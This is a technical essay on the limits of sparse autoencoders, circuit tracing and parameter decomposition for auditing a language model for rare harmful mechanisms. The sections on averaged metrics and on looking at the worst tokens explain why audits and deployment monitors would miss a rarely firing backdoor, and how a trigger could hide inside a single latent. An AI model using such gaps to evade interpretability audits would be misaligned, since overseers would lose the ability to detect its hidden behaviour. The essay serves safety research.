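Researchers use the term *dark matter* for the part of the activations that an SAE fails to rebuild. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) recorded the error vector x − x̂ at about 247,000 tokens, using published SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta.

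They then tried to predict the error from the activation x with a linear rule, which computes each number in the prediction as a weighted sum of the numbers in x. They fitted the weights on 150,000 tokens and tested them on the rest. The rule predicted about half of the error vector, and a similar rule predicted over 90 per cent of the variation in the error's size. Results for individual SAEs ranged from 15 to 72 per cent for the vector and from 70 to 95 per cent for its squared size.

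Missing features would produce this pattern. Suppose each activation is a pair of numbers and the model has one feature along each axis, but the dictionary has a latent only for the horizontal one. At a token where the features have strengths 3 and 2, the activation is (3, 2), the reconstruction is (3, 0) and the error is (0, 2). The rule "set the first number to zero and keep the second" gives the exact error at every token. Mistakes in the SAE's own calculations need not follow any such rule. Shrinkage, the tendency of SAEs to return coefficients that are too small, would also follow one, but the predicted error would then point in nearly the same direction as the activation, which it did not.

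Larger SAEs mostly failed on the same text as smaller ones. Engels and colleagues studied SAEs with between 16,000 and 1 million latents for one layer of Gemma 2 9B. Multiplying a small SAE's error at each token by a single constant predicted a larger SAE's errors well, though less well as the difference in size grew.

For the same layer, Engels and colleagues fitted a curve to the FVU of SAEs with about 60 active latents per token. In the version of the paper published in 2025, the curve is

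FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 × W^(−0.317)

where W is the number of latents. The second term falls as the dictionary grows, and they attribute it to *absent features*, which a larger dictionary would learn. The constant 0.186 is a floor that the curve never goes below. Part of that floor, 0.122, is *nonlinear error*, the part of the activation that neither the SAE nor the linear rule accounts for. The other 0.064 is *linear error*, which the rule can predict but a larger dictionary would still fail to learn.

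| Latents | Absent features | Linear error | Nonlinear error | FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.256 |
| 1 million | 0.034 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.220 |
| 10 million | 0.016 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.202 |

Halving the share due to missing features takes about nine times as many latents. The last row extends the curve to a dictionary ten times the size of the largest one Engels and colleagues had.

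### Whether the floor is real

If the floor is real, an auditor who keeps enlarging the dictionary will still leave nearly a fifth of the variance unexplained. The evidence for the floor is a curve fitted to a handful of dictionaries. The nonlinear error was constant only in the middle layers, and it fell somewhat in other layers as the dictionaries grew.

Gao and colleagues had found a similar floor in GPT-4. Their curves fitted much better with a constant term, which in their formula depends on k, the number of active latents:

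floor = exp(−1.32 − 0.085 × log k)

For k = 60, this gives 0.19, close to the figure for Gemma, although the models and SAE designs differ. For k = 128, it gives 0.18, so allowing more active latents lowers the floor only slowly.

A floor might come from the encoder, which computes all the coefficients in a single pass. Even with a complete dictionary, it could activate the wrong latents or give them the wrong strengths. Alternatively, the activations may contain something that no short sum of directions can describe, such as the unstructured noise that Gao and colleagues mention. Other candidates are features that take up several dimensions, such as circular representations, and "onion-like" features, which do not lie along a fixed direction. Researchers have found onion-like features in small networks trained on artificial tasks.

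To test the encoder explanation, Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower search for better coefficients at each token. With the same number of latents as the SAE, gradient pursuit lowered the total FVU by 3 to 5 per cent and left the nonlinear error almost unchanged.

They also trained new SAEs on the two parts of the error separately. The SAE trained on the linearly predictable part left 54 per cent of that part's variance unexplained, compared with 59 per cent for the nonlinear part, and its latents were about 5 percentage points easier to interpret. The nonlinear part therefore seems to contain fewer missing features, but the differences are small and do not show that it contains none.

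Neither explanation accounts for the whole floor. Engels and colleagues hypothesize that nonlinear error consists mostly of mistakes introduced by the SAE, while structure too dense for a sparse list appears mainly in the linear part. If so, about 0.12 of the floor in Gemma comes from the SAE's mistakes and about 0.06 from structure it cannot represent. They tested the method on artificial activations by adding known amounts of noise before or after the SAE. The estimates tracked the added noise well when they built the activations from an SAE's latents, but the method failed on sums of random directions.

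The hypothesis is compatible with the weak result from gradient pursuit. An SAE can introduce error through wrong coefficients or through latents that point in slightly wrong directions. A better search over the same latents corrects only the coefficients. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) changes the coefficients and the directions together. Its SAE chooses one latent, subtracts its contribution, and chooses the next to match what is left. Because each choice depends on the earlier ones, the encoder can pick out features that a single linear reading of the activation would miss.

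A small calculation shows why the order helps. If two directions of length 1 overlap by 0.5 and have strengths 3 and 1, measuring the activation along each gives 3.5 and 2.5, so the weaker feature looks much too strong. If the encoder first subtracts 3.5 units of the stronger direction, the measurement along the weaker one is 0.75. In artificial data with parent and child concepts, this design preserved the hierarchy, while the existing SAEs distorted it. It also recovered useful features from vision models. These results suggest that better SAEs could remove some of the remainder, but they do not establish a lower floor for large language models.

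Reducing the unexplained remainder doesn't always add features to the list. Engels and colleagues suggest giving SAEs an extra channel for dense structure. This could lower FVU, but the channel's contents would not be separate features that an auditor could inspect. Other methods, such as the tilted loss, mainly move error from some tokens to others.

The remainder also affects what the model does. When Engels and colleagues restored either part of the error to the reconstruction, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to the part's size. So an auditor can't dismiss the nonlinear part as noise that has no effect on the model's predictions. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that newer designs have improved the latents but have not improved our understanding of the error, which might be irreducible.

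### Error nodes in circuit tracing

An unexplained remainder also interrupts any attempt to follow a mechanism through the model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, shows these interruptions. It replaces the model's neurons with a *cross-layer transcoder*, a relative of the SAE. Each of the transcoder's latents reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps rebuild the neurons' output at that layer and later ones.

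For a given prompt, researchers draw a graph of the active latents and their effects on one another and on the model's answer. The transcoder never rebuilds the neurons' output exactly, so they add the difference at each layer and token as an *error node*. The graph then reproduces the model's output on that prompt exactly. An error node affects other parts of the graph, but nothing in the graph explains the node itself, and researchers cannot interpret it.

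The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million latents and an average reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent. A transcoder with 10 million latents for a small research model had an error of 11.5 per cent. Ameisen and colleagues give each graph two scores. Completeness is the share of inputs to the graph's important nodes that does not come from error nodes. The replacement score is stricter and counts only influence that they can trace from the answer back to the words of the prompt.

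One example graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Gaps compound along a path, so if a graph accounts for 80 per cent of the influence at each of two steps, it accounts for only 64 per cent over both. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the paths were longer and the replacement score for the same prompt fell to 0.37, but completeness hardly changed. The cross-layer design thus accounted for more of the influence over whole paths without much reducing the error at each step.

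Researchers then prune the graph so that a person can read it. In another example, the standard setting left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70, while lighter pruning left 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87. So some of what the graph leaves out is missing because the transcoder failed to describe it, and some because researchers removed it to make the graph readable.

The average also hides prompts on which the method fails. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request, written with scrambled spelling and capital letters, for malware that searches for passwords. Haiku refused, but the researchers could not trace the refusal back to the request because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Auditors have particular reason to examine inputs like this, and the transcoder saw few of them in training.

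In the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present the successful cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist, and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Failing to find a mechanism is harder to interpret. In about half the poems they studied, the graph contained latents for a rhyming word that Haiku had planned. In the others, Haiku may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked latents for the planned word.

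Some omissions do not appear as error nodes. Attention layers move information between tokens, and the graphs copy their attention patterns from the original model without explaining them. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that it chose "B" because of a latent for text that follows a "(b)", but not how the model identified 1945 as the correct answer. A graph can therefore have a high completeness score even if it leaves out the most important step.

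### Why an average misses rare mechanisms

Suppose researchers removed the floor and reduced the FVU of a dictionary to almost nothing. That would still tell the auditor little about rare mechanisms, because FVU is an average over tokens. If a missing feature is nearly at right angles to the rest of the error, then

rise in FVU ≈ frequency × share of the variance it carries when it fires

The harmful mechanism in the invented audit fires on one token in 10¹⁰. Suppose that when it fires, its feature accounts for 10 per cent of the typical variance, which would make it one of the strongest features at that token. Leaving it out of the dictionary raises FVU by 10⁻¹⁰ × 0.1 = 10⁻¹¹, for example from 0.22 to 0.22000000001.

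No audit sample of realistic size could reveal such a difference. If the error at individual tokens typically varies by 0.1 around its average, an estimate of FVU from a billion tokens is uncertain by about 0.1/√10⁹, or 3 × 10⁻⁶, which is some 300,000 times the mechanism's effect. In 90 per cent of such samples the mechanism never fires, so it has no effect on the measured FVU. A dictionary could omit ten million such mechanisms, and its true FVU would rise by only 0.0001.

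Putting the reconstruction back into the model doesn't solve the problem, because the loss is also an average. If the model gives the next token a probability 22,000 times too low without the missing feature, the loss at that token rises by 10, but the average loss rises by only 10⁻⁹.

The same arithmetic affects training, since the SAE learns by reducing the average error. If the Gemma curve applied to the invented model's 12 million latents, one more ordinary latent would lower FVU by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. This is about forty times the 10⁻¹¹ reduction from a latent for the harmful mechanism, so training would favor the ordinary latent, which fits the frequency rule.

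FVU limits how much the dictionary can have missed among common features. With an FVU of 0.2, a missing feature that fires on half of all tokens can carry at most about 40 per cent of the variance when it fires. For a feature that fires on one token in 10¹⁰, the limit is too high to rule anything out. A high FVU does not prove that the dictionary missed something dangerous, since the unexplained variance may be noise or harmless detail.

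### Looking at the worst tokens

An auditor can avoid the averaging by computing the error at every token and reading the text where the error is largest. If the harmful mechanism fires on a token in the audit sample and the dictionary lacks its feature, the error at that token should be about 0.1 above the average, perhaps 0.32 instead of 0.22.

Whether this error stands out depends on the errors for the other tokens. If those follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, about 2 per cent of them exceed 0.32, which is 23 million tokens in a sample of a billion. The mechanism would then be far from the top of the list. It would be easy to find only if it dominated the activation.

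The auditor could improve on this by using a finding from the dark matter study, although Engels and colleagues did not use their results for this purpose. A linear rule predicts most of the variation in the size of the error, so the auditor could look for tokens where the error is much larger than predicted. If the rule accounts for 90 per cent of the variation, the remaining standard deviation is about 0.016, and an excess of 0.1 is more than six times that. If the remaining variation followed a bell curve, fewer than one ordinary token in a billion would have such a large excess. Real errors probably have many more extreme values, because misspelled, garbled or otherwise unusual text is hard for the SAE to reconstruct whether or not it triggers anything harmful.

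The same check could run after release, on the model's 10¹² tokens a day. A monitor that flagged one token in a million would produce a million alarms a day, at most 100 of them due to the mechanism. Another program would have to sort the alarms, and the error would show only that the dictionary lacked something present at the token, not what it lacked.

Before release, the largest error in the sample gives no information about tokens outside it, and in nine audits out of ten the sample contains no token on which the mechanism fires. Even when the sample contains the right tokens, a harmful circuit made entirely of common features can leave the error at its ordinary level, because the dictionary already has a latent for each of its parts. Some methods divide the model's weights into parts that sum exactly to the original, but an exact sum does not show which parts work together to cause harm.

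## Checking that the entries are the model's own units

An SAE can reconstruct an activation accurately from directions that the model does not use. Two dictionaries can therefore fit the same model's activations equally well but have different entries, which makes it unclear what a complete list should contain. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique (no other set does as well), complete, and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). An auditor would want such a set, but they argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that SAEs do not find one.

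### Entries that split and merge

The smallest dictionary Templeton and colleagues trained had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. Researchers call this *feature splitting*. Because the number of entries for the same city depends on the size of the dictionary, there is no fixed total against which to measure coverage. Splitting need not hide anything, though, as long as the auditor finds all the pieces.

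Leask and colleagues tested whether larger dictionaries only split old entries or also add new ones. They took SAEs of different sizes for one layer of GPT-2 small and moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the latent contained information that the smaller SAE had missed. If it got worse, the smaller SAE already had that information and the added latent duplicated it. Each larger dictionary contained latents of both kinds, so the smaller ones were incomplete. The method cannot show that the largest dictionary is complete, because there is no larger one to compare it with.

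Some latents in the larger SAEs each resembled several latents in the smaller one. The same problem arises in Smith's example of the coloured shapes, where the sparsity penalty favours one latent for "blue square" over separate latents for "blue" and "square". To look for such compounds, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions in the first SAE's dictionary. It rebuilt the latent for Einstein from entries for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. The model could still have a separate unit for Einstein whose direction lies close to those for related concepts. But an auditor who enlarges a dictionary to reach the smallest units may get more compounds instead.

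Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and using the one that suits the task. An auditor looking for an unknown mechanism can't easily follow this advice, because choosing a suitable size would require knowing something about the mechanism.

### Latents that miss their own cases

A more serious fault occurs when one feature implies another. The word "short" starts with S, so whenever a feature for "short" is present, a feature for "starts with S" is too. As with "blue square", the sparsity penalty is lower for one latent that combines the two directions than for two separate latents. Training therefore favours a "short" latent that includes the S direction, and an S latent that doesn't activate on "short".

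Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues call this *feature absorption* in *A is for Absorption* (2024). They first produced it in artificial data with four features, one present 25 per cent of the time and the others 5 per cent each. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one of the rare features occurred only together with the common one, the common feature's latent did not activate when both were present, which was a fifth of the times the common feature occurred.

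They then found the same pattern in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. One latent seemed to detect tokens that start with S, but it did not fire on "short". A latent for variants of the word "short" fired instead. To find the S direction independently, the researchers trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples. The "short" latent overlapped with this direction only a fifth as much as the main S latent did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along the S direction. Deleting the "short" latent strongly affected the model's ability to name the word's first letter. Deleting the rest of the latent had no significant effect once the researchers had removed its S component.

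An auditor reading the texts where these latents fire would probably label one "starts with S" and the other "short", and would have no reason to doubt either label. The S feature is on the list, but its latent doesn't fire on some words that start with S. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for deceit and another for insurance fraud. If the second has absorbed part of the first, the deceit latent will not fire on insurance fraud. The auditor could then correctly report that the deceit latent plays no part in a circuit that does use the model's representation of deceit.

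Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents per token. Their measure counts only cases where the main latent doesn't activate at all and one other latent clearly takes its place, so it probably underestimates how common absorption is. Absorption requires a latent for the specific case, so a case too rare to have its own latent should still activate the general one, if the dictionary has one.

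### Different runs, different lists

An SAE starts training from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. If SAEs found the model's own units, changing the seed should make little difference. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

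An algorithm then paired each latent in one dictionary with a latent in the other to maximise the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Paulo and Belrose counted a latent as shared if the encoder and decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. Only 42 per cent of the latents were shared. For dictionaries of 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent.

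The researchers then compared nine dictionaries trained on Pythia with different seeds. About 35 per cent of the latents in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Together, the nine dictionaries would therefore contain about 100,000 latents that only one run had found, three times as many as there are in a single dictionary. Latents without a counterpart can still be easy to interpret. One in the first dictionary fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its assigned partner in the second fired on short pieces of longer words.

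The latents that fired least often were the ones no other run reproduced, and an auditor needs these to find rare mechanisms. Agreement between runs also fell as dictionaries grew, though longer training improved it. SAEs trained with the older penalty on the sum of the coefficients agreed more than SAEs that keep only the k largest coefficients, so some of the disagreement comes from the training method.

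Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a less worrying interpretation. In their experiments, the latents that reappeared across seeds accounted for most of the reconstruction and of the model's predictions. The others had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare surface forms of text. In an artificial model, different runs found the same low-dimensional space but divided it into latents differently, as two people might describe the same flat surface using different pairs of axes. Some of the disagreement between runs may therefore not indicate that anything is missing. But a safety audit shouldn't ignore a latent just because its average effect is small, since a harmful mechanism that rarely fires also has a small average effect.

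### The wrong number of active latents

Researchers also choose the average number of latents that fire at each token, called L0. They usually treat it as a compromise between readability and accuracy. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) argues that L0 has a correct value, the average number of features active in the model itself. If L0 is set lower than this, the SAE learns the wrong directions.

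Suppose feature A is present at strength 1, and feature B accompanies it half the time, also at strength 1. If only one latent may fire, a latent that points along A has an average squared error of 0.5, because it misses B whenever B is present. A latent that points along A plus half of B has an average squared error of 0.2. Training will therefore push the latent toward this mixture, although it corresponds to neither feature.

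Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this on artificial data with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. With L0 set to 11, the SAE learned the true features. With L0 set to 5, every latent was a mixture. They also built an SAE from the true features and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the SAE with mixed latents. An auditor who compared these two dictionaries by reconstruction error would have rejected the correct one.

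The mixtures can also contain negative amounts of features that rarely occur together. For example, a latent for French poetry might include a negative amount of "Harry Potter". If L0 is too high, the SAE also mixes features, but it still learns many of them correctly.

The correct L0 is unknown for a real language model, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose looking for it by measuring how much the latents' directions overlap. Latents that mix features share components, so their directions overlap more. In the artificial data, the average overlap was lowest at the correct L0. In Gemma 2 2B, the L0 chosen this way coincided with the best results on tests that detect known concepts from a few latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0. If so, many published dictionaries contain mixtures where an auditor expects single features.

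### Features that always occur together

Even the correct L0 doesn't help if two features always occur together. Suppose the features g₁ and g₂ always have the same strength a in the audit sample. They then contribute

a·g₁ + a·g₂ = a(g₁ + g₂)

and one latent along g₁ + g₂ rebuilds this perfectly. The activations are the same as those of a model with a single feature in that direction, so a reconstruction error of zero would not tell the auditor which model they have. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, who defend the idea that models have definite units, accept that nobody can separate features that coincide exactly in the data.

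A backdoor could produce this pattern if one layer represents both the trigger and the harmful response. The auditor would see one latent that fires on a strange string of characters and might label it with the string and move on. To separate the two features, the auditor would need an input that activates one without the other, or evidence from outside these activations, such as the model's weights.

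### Chess and Othello

Most of these faults are hard to measure in a language model because nobody knows its true features. Board games offer a partial substitute, since the position of every piece is known. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used two small models, one trained on chess and one on Othello, that had learned only from lists of moves. The chess model had seen 16 million human games and predicted a legal move 99.8 per cent of the time. Earlier research had found that both models keep track of the board internally.

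The researchers listed 768 properties of a chess position, such as "there is a white knight on f3", one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares. For Othello, which has two kinds of disc, they listed 128. For each property, they found the latent in the dictionary that detected it best and recorded that latent's F1 score, which combines precision (how often the property is present when the latent fires) with recall (how often the latent fires when the property is present). They called the average of these scores "coverage". It measures how well single latents match a researcher's checklist, not what share of the model's mechanisms an auditor has listed.

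They also tried to reconstruct the whole board by combining every latent that indicated some property with at least 95 per cent precision. For comparison, they repeated both tests with linear probes and with SAEs trained on a model with random weights.

| Test | SAE, random model | SAE, trained model | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Othello coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
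| Chess board | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello board | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

These are the best results from more than 500 SAEs for each game. A score of 0.48 could come from a latent that is right 95 per cent of the time when it fires, but fires in only 32 per cent of the cases it should. The much higher board scores suggest that other latents fire in most of the cases it misses, for example ones for common arrangements of several pieces. If so, the dictionary contains most of the information about the board, but not as one entry per piece and square.

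The probes had an advantage because they learned from labelled positions and the SAEs did not. Their scores show that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses one unit for each square. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their checklist reflects their own idea of which properties matter. Even so, the test revealed a difference between dictionaries of 4,096 and 8,192 latents that the usual measures had missed, with the larger ones scoring better.

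### The theory of atomic features

Peng and colleagues argue that disagreement between dictionaries is compatible with a single set of true features, which they call *atoms*. A small SAE has room for only some of the atoms, and its training text determines which ones it learns. As the dictionary grows, it should recover more of them, starting with the most common.

The theory assumes that every activation is exactly a sum of at most K atoms, and that the atoms' directions are distinct enough to recover the strengths from the sum. To prove that the atoms are unique, Peng and colleagues also assume that any K of them can occur together, with strengths that vary freely. Under these assumptions, no other dictionary can rebuild every activation with fewer than K active entries, and any dictionary with fewer entries in total needs at least 2K active ones.

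Smith's coloured shapes violate the second assumption, since no shape is both red and blue. If colour and shape also always have equal strength, one latent for "red square" can replace separate latents for "red" and "square". Whether the proof applies to a language model therefore depends on how freely the model's features combine, and on whether the part of the activations that SAEs fail to reconstruct is due only to flaws in the SAEs.

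A second result, the *recovery principle*, concerns dictionaries that are too small to contain every atom. A dictionary with m entries recovers an atom if

p ≥ C × T(m)

Here p is the share of inputs in which the atom is active, and T(m) is the sum of these shares for all atoms except the m most common. C is a constant whose value the theory does not specify. The SAE must also allow the right number of active latents and be trained to within a constant factor of the lowest possible error. For any two atoms, the training data must include inputs in which each is active without the other.

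A separate theorem covers general features that accompany specific ones. Suppose the model has atoms for "pet", "dog" and "cat". With one latent for all three, an SAE will represent pets in general. With two, it will learn "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", and no latent will fire on all pets. With three, it can have one for each atom. Absorption would then disappear in a large enough dictionary. Peng and colleagues suspect that the neighbouring San Francisco latents in Anthropic's largest dictionary are combined latents of this kind, and that the SAE allowed too few latents to fire at once.

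Tests of the theory used two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. One test looked at words that begin with "a". For each beginning, the table gives the share of words on which the best general "a" latent fired.

| Latents in the dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
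| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The general latent got worse and then recovered, as the theory predicts. This dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active latents as the largest, which supports the argument in *Sparse but Wrong*.

In another test, about 70 per cent of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 latents had a close match in every larger dictionary. When Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on different collections of text, 26 to 59 per cent of the directions matched. With principal component analysis, an older statistical method, at most 15 per cent matched.

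These results are good evidence that SAEs find some structure that does not depend on their size or training data. They are a weaker test of the theory, which does not predict how many features should persist because C is unknown. Peng and colleagues also have not yet tested the theory on the residual streams that auditors usually study. Their results don't contradict those of Paulo and Belrose, because small dictionaries mostly contain common features, which were the most likely to persist, while the disagreement between seeds was greatest among rare latents. Persistence also could not be tested for the rarest latents in the largest dictionary, since there was no larger dictionary to compare it with.

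The guarantee is weakest for rare atoms. If the frequency of the *n*th most common atom is proportional to 1/n^α, with α above 1, the number of atoms that a dictionary of m latents is guaranteed to recover grows like m^(1 − 1/α). For α = 2 this is the square root of m, so 12 million latents would recover at least about 3,500 atoms times an unknown constant. As α approaches 1, the value in Zipf's law, the guaranteed number almost stops growing with m. SAEs recovered a much larger share of the atoms in simulations, so Peng and colleagues think the true limit is less strict.

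In the invented audit, the harmful mechanism fires on one token in 10¹⁰. Suppose it has its own atom, and that a million other atoms, each active on one token in a billion, also lie beyond the m most common. Their combined frequency is 0.001, ten million times that of the harmful atom. Even with C = 1, the theorem would not guarantee a latent for the harmful atom until the dictionary was large enough to bring the combined frequency of the atoms beyond the m most common down to one in 10¹⁰.

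## Listing mechanisms from the weights

An SAE can't learn a mechanism that never fires in the audit sample, but the auditor already has the weights that will make that mechanism fire after release, and can read all of them. This is the best argument for decomposing the weights instead of the activations, because the resulting list could include a mechanism before anyone has seen it fire.

Goodfire, an interpretability research company, compares studying activations alone to studying a program from its runtime variables, without the source code. The comparison makes weights seem a little easier to read than they are, because weights aren't divided into named functions as source code is. A weight matrix is a table of numbers, any of which may serve many mechanisms at once, so researchers have to find the divisions between mechanisms before they can list them.

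### Writing the weights as a sum

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed a way to look for them, called *parameter decomposition*. They string all the weights of a network into one long vector θ and look for other vectors of the same length that add up to it:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + …

Each component P is a full set of weights, so one can add up any selection of components and run the network with the sum. If the components are the network's mechanisms, a few of them should be enough to process any one input. For example, removing the component that stores the fact that the sky is blue should not worsen the network's answer to a question about tax law.

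Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), trains the components with three losses:

- Faithfulness is the average squared difference between θ and the sum of the components.
- Minimality concerns single inputs. The method estimates from gradients how much each component contributes to the output, runs the network with only the k largest contributors, and penalises any difference from the original output.
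- Simplicity penalises a component for using many independent directions in the weight matrices (a high rank).

Braun and colleagues tested APD on networks whose mechanisms they already knew. One was the network that stores five features as a pentagon in two dimensions. Its weights form a table with two rows and five columns, and only one column matters when a single feature is present, so the natural mechanisms are five tables, each with one column filled in. An older method such as singular value decomposition can split the weight table into at most two parts, but APD found all five. The columns it found pointed in almost exactly the right directions (an average cosine similarity of 0.998 with the true columns) but were about 11 per cent too short. APD also separated 100 functions that a second network computed with 50 neurons, both when the neurons were in one layer and when they were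 spread over two. In both cases some components contained part of a second function, more often with two layers.

APD is far too expensive for large models, because every component takes as much memory as the whole network. It also worked only within a narrow range of settings, and the researcher had to choose k in advance. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, removed these obstacles with a method known as SPD. It splits each weight matrix W separately into very simple pieces, called subcomponents:

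W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

The first subcomponent measures how far an input points along v₁ and adds that amount of u₁ to the output. In other words, it reads v₁ and writes u₁. A subcomponent of a 768 by 3,072 matrix takes 3,840 numbers to store, while a full copy of the matrix takes 2.4 million. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. A mechanism that needs several subcomponents has to be assembled afterwards.

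SPD also replaces the gradient estimate. A small extra network predicts the *causal importance* g of each subcomponent for each input, from 0 (the model can do without it) to 1 (the model needs all of it). During training, the method multiplies each subcomponent by

mask = g + (1 − g) × r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 always stays at full strength, while one with g = 0 may end up at any strength from nothing to full. The complete loss is

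loss = faithfulness + β₁ × (output error, all layers masked) + β₂ × (output error, one layer masked at a time) + β₃ × (sum of gᵖ)

The last term pushes every importance towards zero, and the output errors push back wherever the model really needs the subcomponent. (The researcher sets p and the three weights β.)

The random strengths matter because a test that only removed all the "unimportant" subcomponents together would miss some that the model uses. Suppose two subcomponents cancel each other out on some input. Removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone changes the output. SPD recovered the known mechanisms in all the toy networks from the APD paper, and in two harder ones where APD failed.

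### From toy networks to language models

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applied SPD to a two-layer transformer trained on an artificial task and to part of GPT-2. In April 2026, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues) reported the first decomposition of a whole language model, which had four layers and 67 million weights. The method, VPD, adds two losses to those in SPD. One uses the worst masks that a search can find instead of random ones. The other penalises subcomponents that are important on many tokens, which encourages VPD to split subcomponents that do two unrelated jobs.

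VPD had room for 38,912 subcomponents and used 9,972 of them. About 205 of these were important at a typical token. Many had clear roles, including some in the attention layers, which circuit tracing with transcoders had left unexplained. One subcomponent fired on the word "it", and another on words such as "and", "or" and "but".

The most encouraging result for an auditor is that VPD's list of subcomponents stays about the same length when VPD is given more capacity. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied that capacity from half to four times the original, the number of subcomponents in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, not counting any that fired less than once in a million tokens. With transcoders, the number of latents in use grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary. VPD's training doesn't reward splitting a mechanism into ever narrower pieces, because the masks keep switching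 on pieces that are supposed to be unimportant, and these would spoil the output. A stable list length gives auditors a total against which to measure coverage, which the SAE dictionaries lacked.

How well the list describes the model depends on which subcomponents are running. The last column in the table shows what fraction of its training the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

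| Subcomponents in use | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Important ones only | 2.94 | 12% |

The worst-case masks, found by searching for a harmful combination, did more damage. After 20 search steps, the output differed from the original by a KL divergence of 0.83, meaning the altered model typically gave the original's likely next tokens a probability about 2.3 times too low. After 320 steps the divergence was 40, and the output was unrelated to the original. So masking some combinations of parts that the method labels unimportant can still change the model's behaviour completely. Bushnaq and colleagues think a good decomposition need not withstand every such attack, since a search can exploit random noise in unused parts, but they don't know how much robustness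 is enough.

A post narrated on LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026) calls parameter decomposition "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) give reason to doubt this in *Weights Read and Write Features*. They applied VPD to one matrix in each of three larger models and used an intruder test, in which a language model must pick out the one text on which a component does not fire. VPD scored 0.37 on GPT-2 small, 0.20 on Gemma 2 2B and 0.22 on Qwen3 8B, where guessing scores 0.20. Cao and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, and VPD's developers might have tuned it better, but nobody has shown that it works on models of that size.

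Their own method, ASPD, scored 0.68, 0.62 and 0.57. It learns an SAE alongside the weight components and switches each component on and off with one of the SAE's latents. They also used it to split all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 components. But its loss only requires the components to reproduce each matrix's output on the training text, not to add up to the weights. ASPD, the method applied to the largest models, therefore lacks the property that made the weights attractive for an audit, and it depends on latents that an SAE learns from activations.

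Vigouroux and Sharkey's *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* saves compute in a different way, by identifying only the components that matter for inputs of interest, such as one kind of computer code, and leaving everything else to a single catch-all component. This suits an auditor who already has a suspicion, because an auditor without one would probably leave the harmful mechanism in the catch-all.

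### What an exact sum can hide

VPD splits a weight matrix into subcomponents and puts any difference between the matrix and their sum into a leftover matrix, Δ, so the total is exact by definition. An auditor could fairly say that the list includes every weight in the matrices that were split, but that doesn't mean it includes every mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues did not split the table that turns tokens into activations and back, which holds about 39 million of the model's 67 million weights.

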